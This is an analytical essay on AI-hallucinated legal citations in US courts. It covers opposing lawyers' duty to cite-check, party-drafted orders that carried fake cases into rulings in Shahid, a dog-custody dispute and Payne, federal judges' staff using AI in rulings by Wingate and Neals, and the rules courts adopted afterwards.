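The argument for a duty to check the other side's citations is that the opposing lawyer already reads the brief and benefits from finding its weaknesses. April Dawson, a law school dean in North Carolina, told the ABA Journal that lawyers owe their clients a careful reading of the cases an opponent relies on (*More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*). Anyone who does that should notice when a case does not exist. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (November 2025), a Minneapolis court similarly held that lawyers must respond to each other's arguments, and that this includes "a basic cite-check" of the other side's cases. It complained that judges should not be the last line of defence.

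The main objection is that an innocent client pays for the other side's fault. Stephens wants lawyers to verify every case, statute and quotation in an opponent's filing by hand. By the figures above, this takes about five hours for a brief with 30 citations. A court may order the offender to reimburse the client if the lawyer finds fabrications, but the client bears the whole cost if the brief contains none. Refusing fees raises the same problem, because the loss may fall on a client who could not have known that the lawyer had missed something.

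Thomas Wilkinson, a Philadelphia lawyer who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope". But he accepts that it is no longer enough for lawyers to check only the citations that look odd.

The existing rules mostly support Wilkinson on sanctions. Hoffee and Berman think that Rule 11 would not apply to a lawyer who failed to report an opponent's invented case, unless she also cited it in a document she signed. American lawyers often have to report serious misconduct by other lawyers, but only if they know of it. UIC Law Library notes that lawyers have no duty to investigate every filing. A lawyer therefore has a small incentive not to look up the other side's cases, because she then has nothing to report.

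The disagreement narrows once one asks how thorough the check should be. A lawyer with a database can confirm that cases exist in about half an hour, and her client seems to have little reason to object to that. This check would have exposed all six invented cases in *Withers*. In *Noland* it would have exposed only a few of the errors, because most of the cases were real and finding the other errors required reading them. The objection about cost is much stronger there. A duty on opposing lawyers also cannot help when the opposing party has no lawyer.

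### How courts have ruled in 2026

Judges have criticised opposing lawyers more sharply this year for missing errors, but have generally not punished them. In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit admonished the lawyer who filed invented citations and imposed no other sanction. It added that her opponent's failure to catch them "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

The same court went a little further in June, in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, another immigration appeal. According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026), about half the cases in the immigrant's brief either did not exist or were falsely labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions, and the judges could trace almost none of the quotations to a real case. They fined his lawyer $5,000. At the hearing, they had also asked the government's lawyer whether the government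 should have noticed the errors, and indicated that it could have been more diligent.

In *Landberg*, Judge Valerie Brathwaite Nelson said that anyone who read the brief and looked at the cases would have realised that "it was your responsibility also to alert the court". But her remark at the hearing did not create a binding rule, and in their order the judges asked only whether to sanction the lawyer who had filed the brief. The ABA Journal reports a harsher result in a dispute over custody of a dog, for a Californian who lost an argument on appeal because his own lawyer had put the other side's fake cases into a proposed order.

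Courts have also continued to make lawyers pay the other side's fees over false citations. In March, the Sixth Circuit ordered two Tennessee lawyers to pay their opponents' full legal fees on appeal, double costs, and fines of $15,000 each for more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the judges did not expressly find that AI was responsible. In April, the Oregon Court of Appeals awarded $8,044.25 in fees over fabricated law in *Williams v. Honl* (2026), an opinion by Chief Judge Lagesen. Neither award guarantees that a party who missed the errors will recover its fees.

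### Opponents who found the errors

Opponents sometimes catch even the harder errors. In *Gauthier v. Goodyear* (2024), Goodyear's lawyers reported in a reply brief that two decisions cited against them did not exist. According to eDiscovery Today's *Texas Attorney* (2024), they also found that quotations attributed to as many as six apparently real cases did not appear in those decisions. In *Ferris v. Amazon* (2025), an example Garcia Marmolejo gave, Amazon alerted a Mississippi court to invented cases. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* (2025) reports that opposing lawyers in another Texas case asked for sanctions and won $2,000 in fees and expenses.

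Self-represented litigants can also catch errors. Derence Fivehouse was representing himself when he exposed the false quotations in Rudy Renfer's brief for the Department of Defense. But he appears to be a lawyer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing*, so his success is weak evidence of what a litigant without legal training could do.

Avianca, Goodyear and Amazon are large companies that can pay for careful reading. Several opponents who missed errors were public bodies, including Laredo, New York City and the federal government in immigration appeals. These cases are consistent with the explanation that checking depends on time and money, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

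Published rulings probably understate how often opponents catch these errors. In the bankruptcy case *In re Prince Global Holdings* (April 2026), opposing lawyers noticed invented citations in an emergency motion and told the side that had filed it. That side reported the errors to the court and credited the opposing lawyers, according to Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear*. If it had quietly withdrawn the citations instead, the judge might never have had a reason to write about them.

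## When a judge signs an order that a party drafted

A judge can ignore an invented case in a party's brief, but once she signs a ruling that contains it, the invention becomes the court's own statement of law. In many American trial courts, this can happen without the judge or her staff writing anything, because a party drafts the ruling as a "proposed order" for her to sign.

### How a draft becomes a ruling

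Lawyers may send a proposed order while the judge is still deciding, or write one after she has announced the result. The Sonoma County Superior Court in California used the second procedure in a ruling on legal fees that awarded one side $2,091. The judge told the winner to serve a proposed order on the other side within five days of the date set for argument. The other side then had five days to approve the draft or object "as to form", and the winner would send the draft and any objections to the court.

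A lawyer who objects to the form of a draft order is usually complaining that it does not match what the judge decided. The lawyer and the judge can both check that without opening any of the cited decisions. But a judge who signs a draft adopts every sentence in it, so she should also check that it states the law correctly.

Courts ask for drafts mainly to save time. The lawyer who argued the motion already has the facts and citations, while the judge has other cases waiting. John Browning, a former Texas appeals judge, says in Ars Technica's *It's “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that a judge with a heavy docket could easily adopt bogus citations by signing a lawyer's draft, in family, civil and even criminal cases. TechSpot's *AI-generated legal filings are making a mess of the judicial system* describes judges in many places as routinely rubber-stamping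 such drafts.

The judge's signature changes how later readers treat the text. Appeal judges generally presume that the trial judge followed the law, even where a party's lawyer wrote the order, and leave it to the losing party to show otherwise. Other lawyers may also assume that the court has checked the citations. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026), by a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, describes fake cases gaining legitimacy as they pass through real legal documents.

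### *Shahid v. Esaam*

Nimat Shahid moved to Texas after she and her husband, Sufyan Esaam, separated in July 2021. He filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022 and served her by publication, which usually means printing a notice in a newspaper instead of delivering the papers. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her.

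Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, responded with seven citations, none of which appears to refer to a real case. The trial court held a hearing and denied Shahid's request. Its order, which names Lynch as the person who prepared it, cited two cases, both of which were invented and had appeared in her response.

Shahid's side could have looked up the cases when Lynch first cited them, and the judge could have looked them up before signing the order. The opinion on appeal mentions no objection at either point. Shahid's side reported the two fake cases when it asked the Court of Appeals of Georgia to hear the appeal, and the court granted that request in *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024).

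Lynch did not respond to the accusation. Of the 15 citations in her appeal brief, seven were to invented cases and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with her points. She used one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid's side pay her client's legal fees.

Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, vacated (cancelled) the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. The judges also ordered Lynch to pay Shahid a $2,500 penalty, the most the law allowed. They did not decide who or what had put the fake cases in the order, because an appeal court in Georgia does not resolve disputed facts.

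Lynch had argued that the appeal judges could not review the trial court's findings because Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, appeal judges normally presume that the ruling was correct. Watkins held that Shahid had overcome this presumption by showing that neither case in the order existed. That error was visible in the order itself, without a transcript. Shahid would have found it harder to overcome the presumption if the order had misread a real case.

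### The dispute over Kyra

In the next case, Joan Pablo Torres Campos asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of a dog, Kyra, and visits with her after he and Leslie Ann Munoz had ended their domestic partnership. Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Bonar, represented Munoz for free. The appeal opinion, included in the training materials in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, describes how two fake citations passed from Bonar's first letter into the family court's final order.

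Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer that she would rely on *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*, which supposedly required courts to consider the emotional well-being of the people involved. The volume and page she gave for *Twigg* belong to *People v. Mozingo*, a criminal case. The real *Teegarden* has a different citation and concerns financial support for a sick husband. Munoz then cited *Twigg* in a sworn declaration. Torres disputed her facts in his reply but did not mention that the case was fake.

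A court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, heard the dispute on 19 September 2024 and granted no visits. She directed Torres's lawyer to write the order, although his side had lost. His draft cited both fake cases, and the commissioner approved it as matching her oral ruling. Torres's lawyer had good reason to attack the other side's authorities but copied them into the order, so the error can't be explained by a winner overstating the law.

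Torres appealed, missed a deadline, and asked the appeal court to reinstate his case. Bonar opposed the request, citing *Twigg* and *Teegarden* again, and the judges denied it. Torres did not say that the two cases were invented until his second request. Bonar replied that they were valid and accused Torres's lawyer of incompetence. She added more citations for *Twigg* and a decision date, which were also false. When the judges told her to produce a copy of *Twigg* from an official law reporter, she admitted that the case did not exist.

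Bonar told the judges she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the trial court's record. Her explanation is an example of what Mixon describes, although she had cited both cases herself before the court did.

AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* attributes the invented law to a computer program. It is less certain that a program invented *Twigg*, which came from a blogger's article on Reddit that a friend had sent to Munoz. Nobody established where the blogger got it. Bonar conceded that the details she later gave about the two cases may have come from AI.

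On 5 March 2026, California's Fourth District Court of Appeal held that a judge abuses her discretion if she relies in material part on fictional cases. But the court upheld the order, saying Torres had forfeited that argument because his own lawyer had drafted the order and never objected to the citations. It fined Bonar $5,000.

The forfeiture rule gives parties a reason to report errors while the trial judge can still fix them, and it stops them from saving an objection until after they lose. Without it, a lawyer could draft a defective order, lose, and have the order overturned because of the defect she wrote into it. But the rule also leaves Torres bound by a ruling whose only cited authorities were fictional. The judges accepted that they could overlook the forfeiture, but declined because doing so would have excused his lawyer's failure to check.

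The judges were also confident that a timely objection would have prevented the error. It probably would have, but a trial court can ignore an objection. In *H.C. v. Contreras* (May 2026), a mother asked for a restraining order to protect her son from his father. The father's lawyer cited invented law, and the mother's lawyer promptly told the trial court. The court relied on a non-existent case anyway, and the California Court of Appeal reversed.

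### What the California footnote asks of trial judges

In a footnote to the dog case, the judges recommended that the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, or another suitable committee consider rules or guidelines for judges and lawyers on verifying citations, "particularly" in orders that parties draft for a judge to sign.

Eight days later the judges lengthened the footnote because they had found a gap in the existing guidance. Under a state standard in place since September 2025, judges who use generative AI in deciding cases should take reasonable steps to verify the material, including material others prepare on their behalf, and correct any hallucinations. A separate rule requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt policies with similar requirements for judges and staff. The appeal judges read the standard as applying only when a judge or her own staff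 use AI. It would not cover a trial judge who doesn't use AI, even if a lawyer gives her an AI-written order.

They therefore added that it is "equally important" that judges and court staff who do not use AI themselves "verify the citations contained in proposed orders submitted to them by counsel". The footnote contains no procedure for doing this and no penalty for a judge who fails to. It also does not specify whether a judge has to read each case or only confirm that it exists.

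The main text of the opinion is stricter on that last point. In it, the judges call it "imperative" for both the court and the parties to verify that the citations in every order are genuine and support the points for which they are cited. Checking that support requires reading the cases as well as looking them up.

### *Payne v. State*

In 2019 Hannah Payne followed Kenneth Herring after he drove away from the scene of a crash near Atlanta, and shot him dead. A jury convicted her of murder in 2023, and she received a life sentence plus 13 years. She asked for a new trial. According to Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases*, her appeal lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, argued that her trial lawyer had failed to research two defences that might have helped her.

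Deborah Leslie, the prosecutor, used AI to draft her briefs against the request and a proposed order refusing it. She emailed the proposed order to the trial court and its staff attorney, and on 12 September 2025 Judge Jewel Scott signed an order that Leslie had largely written. Law&Crime's *Citations to cases that don't exist* found that the proposed order had 37 pages and the signed order had 33, but both had the same number of citations. Layout might explain some of the difference in length, but Leslie also said that the order had been revised, so somebody at the court probably edited the text without removing any of the authorities.

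The case reached the Georgia Supreme Court on 18 March 2026. Chief Justice Nels Peterson raised the citations after both lawyers had finished their arguments. He said that at least five of the cases in the order did not exist and that at least five more citations, including three with invented quotations, did not support the points they were cited for. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don't exist* (2026) reports that Leslie at first denied that the citations were in her draft. Peterson pointed out that the same cases were in her brief.

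Fleischman apologised to the justices for missing the errors and said that he does not always read every case his opponent cites. He had the order and his client was serving a life sentence, so even a strong motive to find errors does not guarantee that a lawyer will look for them.

Nine days after the hearing, Leslie admitted that she had used AI and that nobody had checked the citations. She listed twelve more cases from her trial briefs that did not support her points. The justices then found that one of the twelve, *Bryant v. State*, appears not to exist, and that she had left out *Hamm v. State*, a real case that did not support her point. The trial court had cited both in its order.

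Leslie (2026) still asked the justices to uphold the trial court's decision, arguing that the evidence did not support the two unused defences. The justices did not decide whether she was right. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), issued on 5 May, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the order and told the trial court to write a new one free of fictitious or misattributed cases. It also barred the lawyers for both sides from preparing the new order. Payne's conviction stands in the meantime.

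The justices suspended Leslie from practising in their court for six months and required her to complete twelve extra hours of legal training. They also admonished her office, which two of them opposed. They did not sanction Judge Scott, but noted that their decision did not affect any proceedings by the commission that disciplines Georgia's judges. They advised trial courts to review proposed orders carefully because a lawyer may have used AI to write them.

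### How long the errors stood

| Case | Trial court's decision | First report of the fake cases | Appeal ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* | between October 2023 and July 2024 | by 18 July 2024 | 30 June 2025, order vacated |
| Dog custody | hearing on 19 September 2024 | August 2025 or later | 5 March 2026, order upheld |
| *Payne* | 12 September 2025 | 18 March 2026 | 5 May 2026, order vacated |

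In *Shahid*, the order stayed in force for more than eleven months after the appeal court agreed to hear a complaint that the order cited fake authorities. In the dog case, at least ten months passed between the hearing and the first report, and the order still stood after that report. The delay in *Payne* was shorter, but the justices had to find the problem themselves.

All three errors were discovered because the losing side appealed. If Torres had accepted the decision about Kyra, *Twigg* would probably still be cited in a San Diego court file as the reason for it.

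### What the practice saves and what it costs

Party drafting does save judges time, and a party's draft can be accurate. The drafter knows the evidence and, if she has won, wants an order that will survive an appeal. Lynch's client has to go through another hearing, and Georgia's prosecutors have to defend Payne's conviction again without the order they had won. A winner who understands that risk has a good reason to check every case the draft cites. Two appeal courts wrote about the practice in these disputes, and neither told trial judges to abandon it. Georgia's justices barred party drafting only for Payne's new order.

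Folsom, a commentator in Maine, is much more critical. He writes that before *Payne* he had not known that judges let prosecutors write orders in homicide cases, and he wants the judge disciplined for acting as a rubber stamp. It is fair to expect more care in such a serious case, but the judges in the smaller cases could have checked the citations at least as easily. The orders in *Shahid* and the dog case each rested on two fake citations. If confirming that a case exists takes a minute, as in the earlier example, each judge could have exposed both in about two minutes.

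The larger problem is that no one at the court drafts the order independently. A clerk who writes an order from scratch has to decide which authorities to use and will usually open a decision before describing it, so she finds out if it doesn't exist. A clerk who receives a finished draft can correct the dates, shorten the argument and match the result to the judge's notes without opening any of the cited decisions. The edits to Leslie's draft are consistent with that kind of review.

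The problem recurred in Georgia within weeks. In a decision of 10 June 2026, quoted in EDRM's *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026), the state's Court of Appeals found at least one hallucinated case in an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted. The lawyer had also misquoted real cases, applied federal law on motions to dismiss, and ignored binding Georgia precedent. A judge who knew Georgia procedure could have noticed some of this without looking up any citations, which suggests that the trial court did not read the draft closely. The trial court had presumably signed the order before the warning in *Payne*, so the decision is weak evidence about whether that warning worked.

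Courts that draft their own orders are only partly protected. A clerk in a hurry can copy a fake case from a brief into her draft, and judges' staff now make AI errors of their own. Some orders also need less care than others. The fee award in Sonoma County needed little more than a sum and a date, and a judge can safely let a party write that. The commissioner in the dog case could have recorded her decision and her findings about the couple without citing any case.

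When an order does need legal authority, the judge could ask the drafter to attach each cited decision, downloaded from an official source. Bonar's defence of *Twigg* failed as soon as the appeal judges asked for a copy. The lawyer who chose the citations would do most of the work, and a missing case would be obvious before the judge signed. Attaching the decisions would help less with the real cases in Leslie's draft that did not support her points, because someone at the court would still have to read them.

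## When judges and their staff use AI

Judges who don't let parties write their orders still depend on drafts by their own staff, and those drafts can contain invented material too. In July 2025, two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, each withdrew a ruling after litigants complained of errors in it. Both later said that someone working for them had used AI.

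### How a draft moves through chambers

A law clerk or intern usually writes the first draft of a ruling after reading both sides' filings and researching the law. If the chambers follow the federal handbook's advice, a clerk who did not work on the draft then checks its citations. The judge edits the draft, and once she approves it, her staff post it on the docket, the court's official list of documents in the case. An order normally binds the parties once it is posted.

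AI can enter this process at almost every step. An intern might ask a chatbot for cases on a point of law, and a clerk might use one to summarise the evidence or write the background section. Some judges use AI themselves. Citation-checking software now contains AI too, and Wingate (2025) says in a letter about his ruling that his clerks use such a tool and review its results. A clerk can also copy AI text from a party's brief or proposed order without opening a chatbot.

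The second clerk and the judge see a finished draft. Unless the person who wrote it tells them which parts AI generated, they have to check everything or accept some of it without checking.

Outsiders have even less information. Ben Cooper, a University of Mississippi law professor who studies AI, commented on Wingate's order before anyone had admitted using AI. In an article carried by News From The States, he said it might be virtually impossible to know whether the judge's staff had used it. Appeal judges can also be unsure. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (2026) quotes a February 2026 decision, *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. The trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in a case on Texas election law, and the appeal judges wrote that they were uncertain whether he meant the case before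 them.

### Judge Wingate's restraining order

In June 2025 a group of teachers, students, parents and organisations sued to block House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July Wingate granted them a temporary restraining order, which stops the other side from acting for a short time until the court can hold a fuller hearing. The Fifth Circuit later went through his order in detail, as Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, and Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, both recount. The order contained:

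- the names of 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, among them the Mississippi Library Association and a student union at Jackson State University
- two defendants, the state superintendent of education and the commissioner of higher education, whom nobody had sued in those roles
- four phrases in quotation marks, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", that do not appear in the law
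- a claim, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law
- references to declarations (sworn written statements) by four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist
- a citation to *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a decision of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Virginia and neighbouring states, which does not exist

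Most of these are errors about the case itself, and each is plausible. A library association might well join a suit over what schools may teach, and readers would expect a law on that subject to mention critical race theory. Someone reading without the complaint and the text of the law at hand would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

The false evidence also concerned harm to the plaintiffs, who must show that they will probably suffer serious harm without a restraining order to get one. Sworn statements from people affected by the law and evidence that universities have already closed programmes can show this.

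The state's lawyers found most of the errors within two days. On 22 July they filed a motion asking the judge to clarify the order, which the plaintiffs did not oppose. The law firm Ropes & Gray quotes their summary of the errors in its list of court rules and orders on AI. The summary covers the parties, the unsupported allegations, the false quotations and the four declarations, but no invented case. The lawyers could spot the errors they listed by reading the order, because they knew who had sued their clients and what the law said, but they would have had to look up *Cousins* to find that it was invented.

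On 23 July Wingate replaced the order on the docket with a corrected version, which he backdated to 20 July. Five days later the state's attorney general asked him to explain the errors and to restore the original to the docket alongside the new version, so that the appeal court would have a complete record. He refused on 1 August. *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* (ABA Journal) reports that he attributed the problems to "clerical errors". According to *Judge Won't Clarify How Opinion Came To Include Errors* (Mealey's, 2025), he reasoned that nothing required a court to preserve an opinion it had corrected, and that the request for clarification went beyond what the federal rule on correcting judgments allows.

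At that point, the use of AI was only a suspicion. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, told the ABA Journal she was almost certain AI was involved, because she had never heard of a judge or law clerk making up a case name or a quotation. Her reasoning is plausible, since clerks misread cases and copy the wrong page number but have no obvious reason to invent four witnesses.

Robinson notes that the local news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the *Cousins* citation in July. The corrected order still cited *Cousins* in August, when Wingate incorporated the order by reference into a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement until the case is over.

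### What the judge's letter explains

Wingate explained the errors only after a senator asked about them. Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the courts, wrote to him on 6 October 2025, listing the wrong parties, the misquoted law, the unsupported facts and the four missing declarations (Grassley, 2025). Wingate replied on 21 October through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

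The judge wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket, and had entered nothing confidential. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but somebody had posted this one before any of those reviews. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight". He explained that he had used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the legal reasoning or the result.

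He also defended removing the original, because he thought a flawed order on the docket would confuse people, particularly self-represented litigants, who might cite it in later cases. The worry is reasonable, but the state had asked him to restore it as a superseded order, and labeling it that way would have warned readers without hiding the text. Wingate also pointed out that a docket entry of 23 July recorded the replacement, but he did not explain until October how the errors had got into the original.

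The letter also doesn't explain why the replacement order still cited *Cousins*. If the order of 20 July was an early draft that had skipped review, the replacement should have been reviewed. Either the chambers skipped the review again or the reviewers missed a case that a single search would have exposed. The citation also fits badly with the claim that the clerk used Perplexity only to summarise the docket, because an appeal decision is legal authority, not a fact about the case. The clerk may have copied it from somewhere else, or the tool may have supplied more of the draft than Wingate knew.

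Even Wingate's letter contains an error. He gives the case number correctly at the start, as a 2025 case, but then twice cites it as a 2021 case. The mistake is harmless, and nothing suggests that AI was responsible, but it shows how easily a wrong detail gets through even when the author has every reason to be careful.

### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

The state appealed the preliminary injunction. Before the hearing, the Fifth Circuit told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether another judge should take over the case, "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court" (MyJoyOnline, *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*). The attorney general's office wanted a new judge, according to a report from the hearing on 31 August 2026 (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). Judge Jerry Smith asked a lawyer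 whether the appeals judges could be confident that the invented names and statements "didn't infect [the district judge's] ultimate reasoning" (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026).

It was also at this hearing that the judges learned *Cousins* did not exist, thirteen months after a newspaper had raised the question.

On 22 October they vacated the injunction and directed the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign the case. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a post on a partisan conservative blog, reproduces long passages of Smith's opinion. Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and wrote that Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". He also criticised Wingate for insisting that the invented claims had played no part in his reasoning. Smith asked why the claims were in the order if they were irrelevant, and why the order was still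 justified without them if they were relevant.

Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined the whole opinion. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only its final paragraph, which states the outcome. All three judges therefore agreed that the case should go to a new judge, but only two joined the criticism of Wingate.

American appeal courts rarely take a case away from a trial judge. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for doing so, and Arrington reports that the judges found both met. They relied on legal errors as well as the invented material. Smith concluded that Wingate had misread Supreme Court and Fifth Circuit precedents, apparently to suit a policy agenda, and spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read the law. Because the opinion treats the fabrications and the legal errors together as "extraordinarily grave errors", it is hard to tell whether the fabrications would have been enough on their own.

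The judges did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional. The plaintiffs, who had neither written the order nor opposed its correction, lost an injunction that had protected them for about fourteen months. Their lawyer said the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or after the court refused one, according to an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times as *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). The state had been unable to enforce the law for more than a year because of an injunction that incorporated an order citing a fictional case.

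### Judge Neals's intern

On 30 June 2025, Judge Neals denied a motion to dismiss (a request to end a lawsuit early) in a case concerning the drug company CorMedix. His ruling contained different kinds of errors from Wingate's. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions*, it misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed invented quotations to court decisions and to the defendants.

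A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research. In a letter to the Administrative Office, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, Neals wrote that the intern had acted without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers forbid using generative AI to research or draft rulings, and the intern's law school bans it in internships. Neals also wrote that the ruling was an early draft that should never have reached the docket, and that it had not gone through the usual layers of review.

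The Mississippi chambers let a clerk use AI and relied on review to catch any errors, while the New Jersey chambers banned AI. By the judges' own accounts, both approaches failed when someone posted a draft that nobody had checked. A ban can reduce how often staff use AI, but a judge who relies on the ban may also be less suspicious of a draft because she believes no AI was used.

Nobody outside the two chambers has verified these accounts. The explanation that a draft was accidentally released early is also the most favorable to the judge, because it implies that he would have found the errors if he had reviewed the text. *Cousins* gives some reason to doubt that explanation for Wingate, but there is no evidence against it for Neals.

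### Why a false ruling is harder to correct

An opponent can answer a brief before the judge acts on it, but normally nobody outside chambers sees a draft ruling. Some courts in California publish tentative rulings and let the lawyers argue against them, but in most American courts the parties first read a decision when it is already binding. In Mississippi, the attorney general's staff had every reason to read the restraining order closely and filed their list of errors quickly, but by then the order had blocked a state law for two days. A losing party without a lawyer may never compare the judge's quotations with their sources.

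The winning party is even less likely to complain. Lawyers have a reason to expose an invented case in an opponent's brief, but a party who has just won a restraining order gains nothing by pointing out that evidence the judge cited does not exist. In Mississippi, the state had to ask for the correction, though the plaintiffs did not oppose it.

The complaint then goes to the person who made the mistake. Wingate ruled on the motion about his own order and decided how much to explain and whether the public could see the original. A lawyer cannot remove a false brief from the docket on their own. Smith wrote in a footnote that the judges were "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original order to a later motion, since Wingate had removed it from public view. The judge a party accuses will also decide the rest of its case, which must discourage some complaints.

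If the judge refuses, the party can appeal, but that takes time and money. American appeal courts generally do not hear appeals against temporary restraining orders because the orders last for such a short time. Mississippi had to wait for the preliminary injunction and appeal that instead, and the decision came fifteen months after the original order. The Volokh Conspiracy advises litigants to check every ruling that goes against them for hallucinations, since this costs less than an appeal. This is good advice for litigants who can follow it, as those in both of these cases did, but it makes the losing party responsible for checking the court's work.

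Matthewman (2026), a judge, opens an article in the legal newspaper Law360 by imagining a colleague who wakes up to learn that an order she has already entered contains false citations. Wingate and Neals also learned of the errors in their orders only after issuing them.

### What judges and lawyers risk

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh $2,500, partly for how she behaved once it questioned her brief. Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026) quotes the decision, which called her answers to the judges' questions "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable". Eight months later, the same court considered the case of a judge who had told the parties that no further explanation was warranted, and it imposed no penalty.

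The difference is even larger in replacing false text. Under *Lnu v. Blanche*, a lawyer may not quietly replace an invented citation with a real one, but Wingate replaced an entire order without explaining what had been wrong with it.

Part of the difference is that Rule 11 applies to people who present papers to a court, not to judges issuing rulings. An appeals court's usual powers are to cancel the ruling or send the case to someone else. Complaints about a federal judge's conduct go through a separate disciplinary procedure, and only Congress can remove a federal judge. The Washington Times (2025) raised the question of accountability soon after the two withdrawals, noting that federal judges have lifetime appointments and few outside checks. State judges can also escape a sanction on appeal, as the judge who signed the order in *Payne* did.

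There is a good argument for treating judges differently. If appeal judges could fine a trial judge for a bad ruling, she might start deciding cases to avoid being fined. But that argument applies to her judgment about the law and the facts. It is much weaker when the complaint is that nobody checked whether four witnesses existed, because that check requires no judgment.

Because of the errors, Wingate lost the case to a new judge, and an appeal court publicly criticised him after 41 years on the bench. He wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct but did not say what it was. The parties bore the greatest practical burden, because they now have to argue much of the dispute again.

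### The new rules for chambers

The Administrative Office set up a task force on AI and issued interim guidance to the federal courts in July 2025, the same month both judges withdrew their rulings. As quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the guidance warns judges and staff against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that they use "extreme caution" when applying AI to new legal questions and independently verify everything AI produces. It also reminds them that they and whoever approves the use of AI are accountable for the work.

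This is sensible advice, but it would have added little to what the two chambers already had. Wingate's staff were supposed to review every draft several times, and Neals's were not supposed to use AI. Both judges say people departed from normal practice. A recommendation to verify does not prevent someone from posting a draft before anyone has checked it.

Wingate's own new procedure is more specific. A second law clerk must review every draft independently before he sees it, and staff must print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Like attaching decisions to a proposed order, this should expose invented cases. It would have done little about the other errors in his order:

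| Error in the July 2025 order | What a checker needs | Would printing the cited cases expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs and defendants not in the case | the complaint | No |
| Phrases missing from the law | the text of House Bill 1193 | No |
| Universities said to have cancelled programmes | the evidence in the record | No |
| Declarations by four unknown people | the docket | No |
| *Cousins* | a legal database | Yes |

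The second clerk could catch the rest, but only if she checks the facts against the case file as carefully as she checks the citations. A simple extension of Wingate's rule would require attaching the declarations and the quoted sections of the statute as well. Someone also has to make sure that no draft reaches the docket before the second clerk approves it, because by Wingate's account the review already existed and the draft was docketed without it.

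The printing rule might also miss text that a judge adopts from an earlier order. The preliminary injunction incorporated the corrected restraining order by reference, so a clerk who printed only the cases named in the injunction would not have looked for *Cousins*. Wingate wrote to the Administrative Office that he had introduced the new procedure "immediately", but the false citation was still in his corrected order at the time, and it stayed there until the appeal judges asked about it. This suggests that nobody applied the procedure to the order that had prompted it.

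Neals's ban is simpler than Wingate's procedure and easy to explain to an intern. But it is harder to apply than it looks, because the ordinary research and citation-checking products that chambers pay for now include AI. The ban also gives the judge no way to detect violations. To do that, someone would still have to open the cited decisions, as Wingate's procedure requires.

Nobody appears to have tested the interim guidance or either judge's rules. A court could do so at little expense by planting a few invented cases, altered quotations and false parties in practice drafts, giving the drafts to second clerks under normal deadlines, and counting how many of the errors they find.

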